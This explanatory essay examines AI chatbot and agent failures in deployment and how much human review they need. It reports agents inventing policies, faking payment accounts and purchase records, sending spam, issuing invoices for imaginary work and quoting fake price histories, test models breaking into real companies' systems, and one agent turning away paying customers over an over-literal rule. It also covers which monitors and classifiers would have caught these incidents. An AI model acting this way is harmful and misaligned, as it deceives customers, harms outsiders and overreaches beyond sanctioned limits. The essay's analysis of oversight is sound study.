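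Nobody established that Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so an employee may well have written the reply in advance. If so, Air Canada could have corrected the answer for every customer by checking the chatbot's text against the policy page once, without having a person review every conversation.

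People also get refunds wrong, as the tribunal did in this ruling. Moffatt correctly gave the total price of the two tickets as $1,640.36, but the tribunal changed it to $1,630.36. It made another $10 error when calculating the reduced fare for the first flight. As a result, Moffatt received about $20 less than the tribunal's method would have given without the errors.

### Invented rules at Cursor and in New York

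Hallucination clearly caused a customer support failure at Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool. In April 2025 some customers found that the software logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to support, and a chatbot replied that a subscription covered only one device. The company had no such policy. The reply went out without review and spread on internet forums, where several customers said they were cancelling. A co-founder apologised and said that Cursor would label AI replies in future.

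New York City opened a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024, The Markup, a news organisation, reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot online with warnings to check its answers. Business owners therefore had to do the checking themselves, though many presumably asked because they didn't know the law. In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he planned to shut the chatbot down.

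### Anthropic's office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small snack shop from a fridge in its San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with the customers, nearly all of whom were employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, refilled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler.

Some of the agent's errors were hallucinations. Anthropic reports that for a time the agent told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee called Sarah, and promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

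Most of the money was lost through poor business decisions, which a reviewer who checked only whether the agent's statements were true would have missed. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though, as one of them remarked, they made up 99% of its customers. It agreed to stop offering discount codes but resumed within days. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

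Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic still gave the agent no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, was a weaker check. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it denied. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic notes that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

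Customers could still cheat the shop. Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic let them try the shop, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

By June 2026 Andon's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, doubted that people could run the vending machine much better. He has an interest in saying so, because Andon builds such businesses. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remark and describes a trial at Fortune, where about 25 journalists asked a similar agent to buy supplies for a conference and tried to break it. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper and refused to buy firearms. But dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, and it recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods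 arrived barely in time. The false records were part of the problem, because anyone who read them would have seen no reason to step in.

### Agents with bank accounts

Andon went on to larger businesses, including a café in Stockholm where an agent running on Google's Gemini hired the staff and ordered supplies. In roughly its first month, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, including setup costs, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent got permits for outdoor seating and arranged the electricity. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee blamed the agent's limited memory. Once an old order dropped out of the text the model could process, the agent had no record of it.

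The agent that manages Andon's shop in San Francisco had a similar problem when it forgot the lateness policy it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody had to remind the agent of the policy before it recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Forgetting a rule is not hallucination and needs a different remedy, such as keeping the shop's policies in a file that the software always shows the model.

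The most recent test gave leading models $1,000 for each business they started. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 businesses, five for each of three models, and all of them lost money. They had bank accounts, debit cards and email, and their rules banned unsolicited messages. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results for each model:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
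|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least, much as a model can get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question. It filed 21 requests for human help and turned away paying customers because it took a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally. Gemini 4 Neon finished tasks that the others passed to a person, but it promised customers things it didn't yet have and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date.

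The most independent agent was also the one that made things up, but five businesses per model are too few to establish a pattern. The test lasted just over three days, and many businesses run by people would also show a loss in that time.

Agents with fewer rules did more harm to outsiders. For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing, and the test had cost nearly $3,200. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a forum and sent them spam. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8's messages, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The company voided the invoices immediately.

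An invoice for imaginary work is a false statement, so it counts as a hallucination under most definitions. But the agent more likely sent it because it was told to bring in money and not told to avoid this method than because it had muddled its records, as the word "hallucination" suggests. Requiring an employee to approve each new kind of action would have taken little effort, and an employee who saw the first invoice could have stopped them all.

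An owner who looks only at profits can miss bad behaviour. Andon Labs (2026) describes in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* how the models ran simulated shops. GPT-6 Sol turned $500 into an average of $14,428 over a simulated year, but it kept goods it hadn't paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 quoted suppliers fake price histories.

### Test models that broke into real systems

In 2026 Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's machine. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

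Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three incidents, the earliest from April, on 30 July after a review of 141,006 test runs. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

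At first Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than a model fault, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Its researchers had shown the tool results from the Mythos 5 run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also restarted the run from various points with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model then mentioned possible harm more often, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two faults "biased reasoning" and "recklessness".

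"Hallucination" is a poor description of this case. The claim that the internet was a simulation was false, but it came from Anthropic's instructions, so the model was faithful to its source in that respect. If a false belief had been the only cause of the model's behaviour, stronger evidence against that belief should also have changed the behaviour more than it did.

The term "stochastic parrot" is no more helpful. To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. It tried and failed to get the money, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Someone can still describe this as recombined text, but that description would not help them predict that a model will work around one obstacle after another.

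Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so approving every step would have been long and tedious for a person. Some software might have done it better. In later tests, the classifiers that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended.

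The newer models take harmful actions less often but are still not safe. In a simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is running two pilots in which doctors check an AI system's work less as it builds up a track record. In the first, which began in January 2026, software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. It covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software is not allowed to handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

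According to Healthesystems, a physician reviews prescription renewals before they go to a pharmacy for the first 250 patients, and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) reports instead that physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10% of cases after that.

By the 3/*n* rule, 250 cases without an error would put the overall error rate below about 1.2%. But 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one patient per drug, so a fault that affected a single drug could easily go unnoticed. Missing such a fault would be much less likely with 250 renewals in each category.

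Physicians have not always agreed with Doctronic's AI prescription refill system. Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, according to TechTarget.

A disputed renewal isn't always an error, since two doctors might also disagree, and the published percentages don't separate false statements from differences of clinical judgement. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. If the same percentages held for the next 1,000 patients, with one request each, about 65 renewals would reach pharmacies before a physician reviewed them and disagreed.

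Doctors' organisations objected early. In a letter on 20 April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The state answered that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, which is a fair defence of the first stage but doesn't address the later ones. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

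The second pilot lets software from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, the error rate is probably below 3%, and if there are still none after 500, it is probably below 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches 70%, they rise to about 4.3% and 0.9%.

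For a mild skin treatment, a limit of 0.9% may be good enough. But it does little to rule out rare, serious harm, such as a dangerous reaction in one patient in 10,000 that a doctor would have foreseen. Nolla's software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and this restriction protects better against such harm.

### How organisations deploy agents

Most organisations have been more cautious than Andon Labs. *Measuring Agents in Production* (December 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. It found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Anthropic's 2026 study of its customers' agents likewise found that a person was involved in most tool calls. Both studies predate the models released this autumn, which can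 work for much longer.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI customer service assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people for customer service again. Quality can fall even when a chatbot's answers are all correct, for instance if it can't solve the customer's problem.

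ChatSee, a vendor, claims that fewer than 10% of agent failures involve hallucination. This is plausible, given how little of Project Vend's losses came from false statements. But the percentage depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination or a failure, and a vendor has its own reasons for publishing it. It also measures how often such failures occur, not how much damage they do.

### Who pays for the errors

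A shop that rents a model usually can't recover losses from its errors from the provider. La Malfa and colleagues found in 2023 that most such services came with commercial licences, and that providers could replace a model with little notice. OpenAI's consumer terms from December 2024 warned that output may be inaccurate and made users responsible for evaluating it, with human review where appropriate. They also capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or a year's fees.

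The shop would also have difficulty passing the loss on to its own customers, at least if other courts follow the Moffatt ruling. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but lost that point because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so the ruling does not settle whether a clear disclaimer would have worked.

New European Union rules make some of these losses harder to avoid. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defect injures someone, damages their private property or destroys their data, the manufacturer has to pay compensation even if it wasn't careless, and it can't use contract terms to avoid this. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a customer whom the refund chatbot wrongly denies £40. It might help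 someone who got an electric shock after following a chatbot's instructions for cleaning a kettle.

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a business's general liability policy may no longer cover what its chatbot tells people. In 2025 the company Armilla began offering specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A chatbot that was wrong about 2% of refunds at the assessment, and still is, would probably not qualify.

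A shop whose insurance excludes AI errors should count the full cost of a mistake when deciding whether to pay for review. If the policy covers such errors, the shop loses less from a mistake and has less financial reason to check, unless the insurer requires review as a condition of cover.
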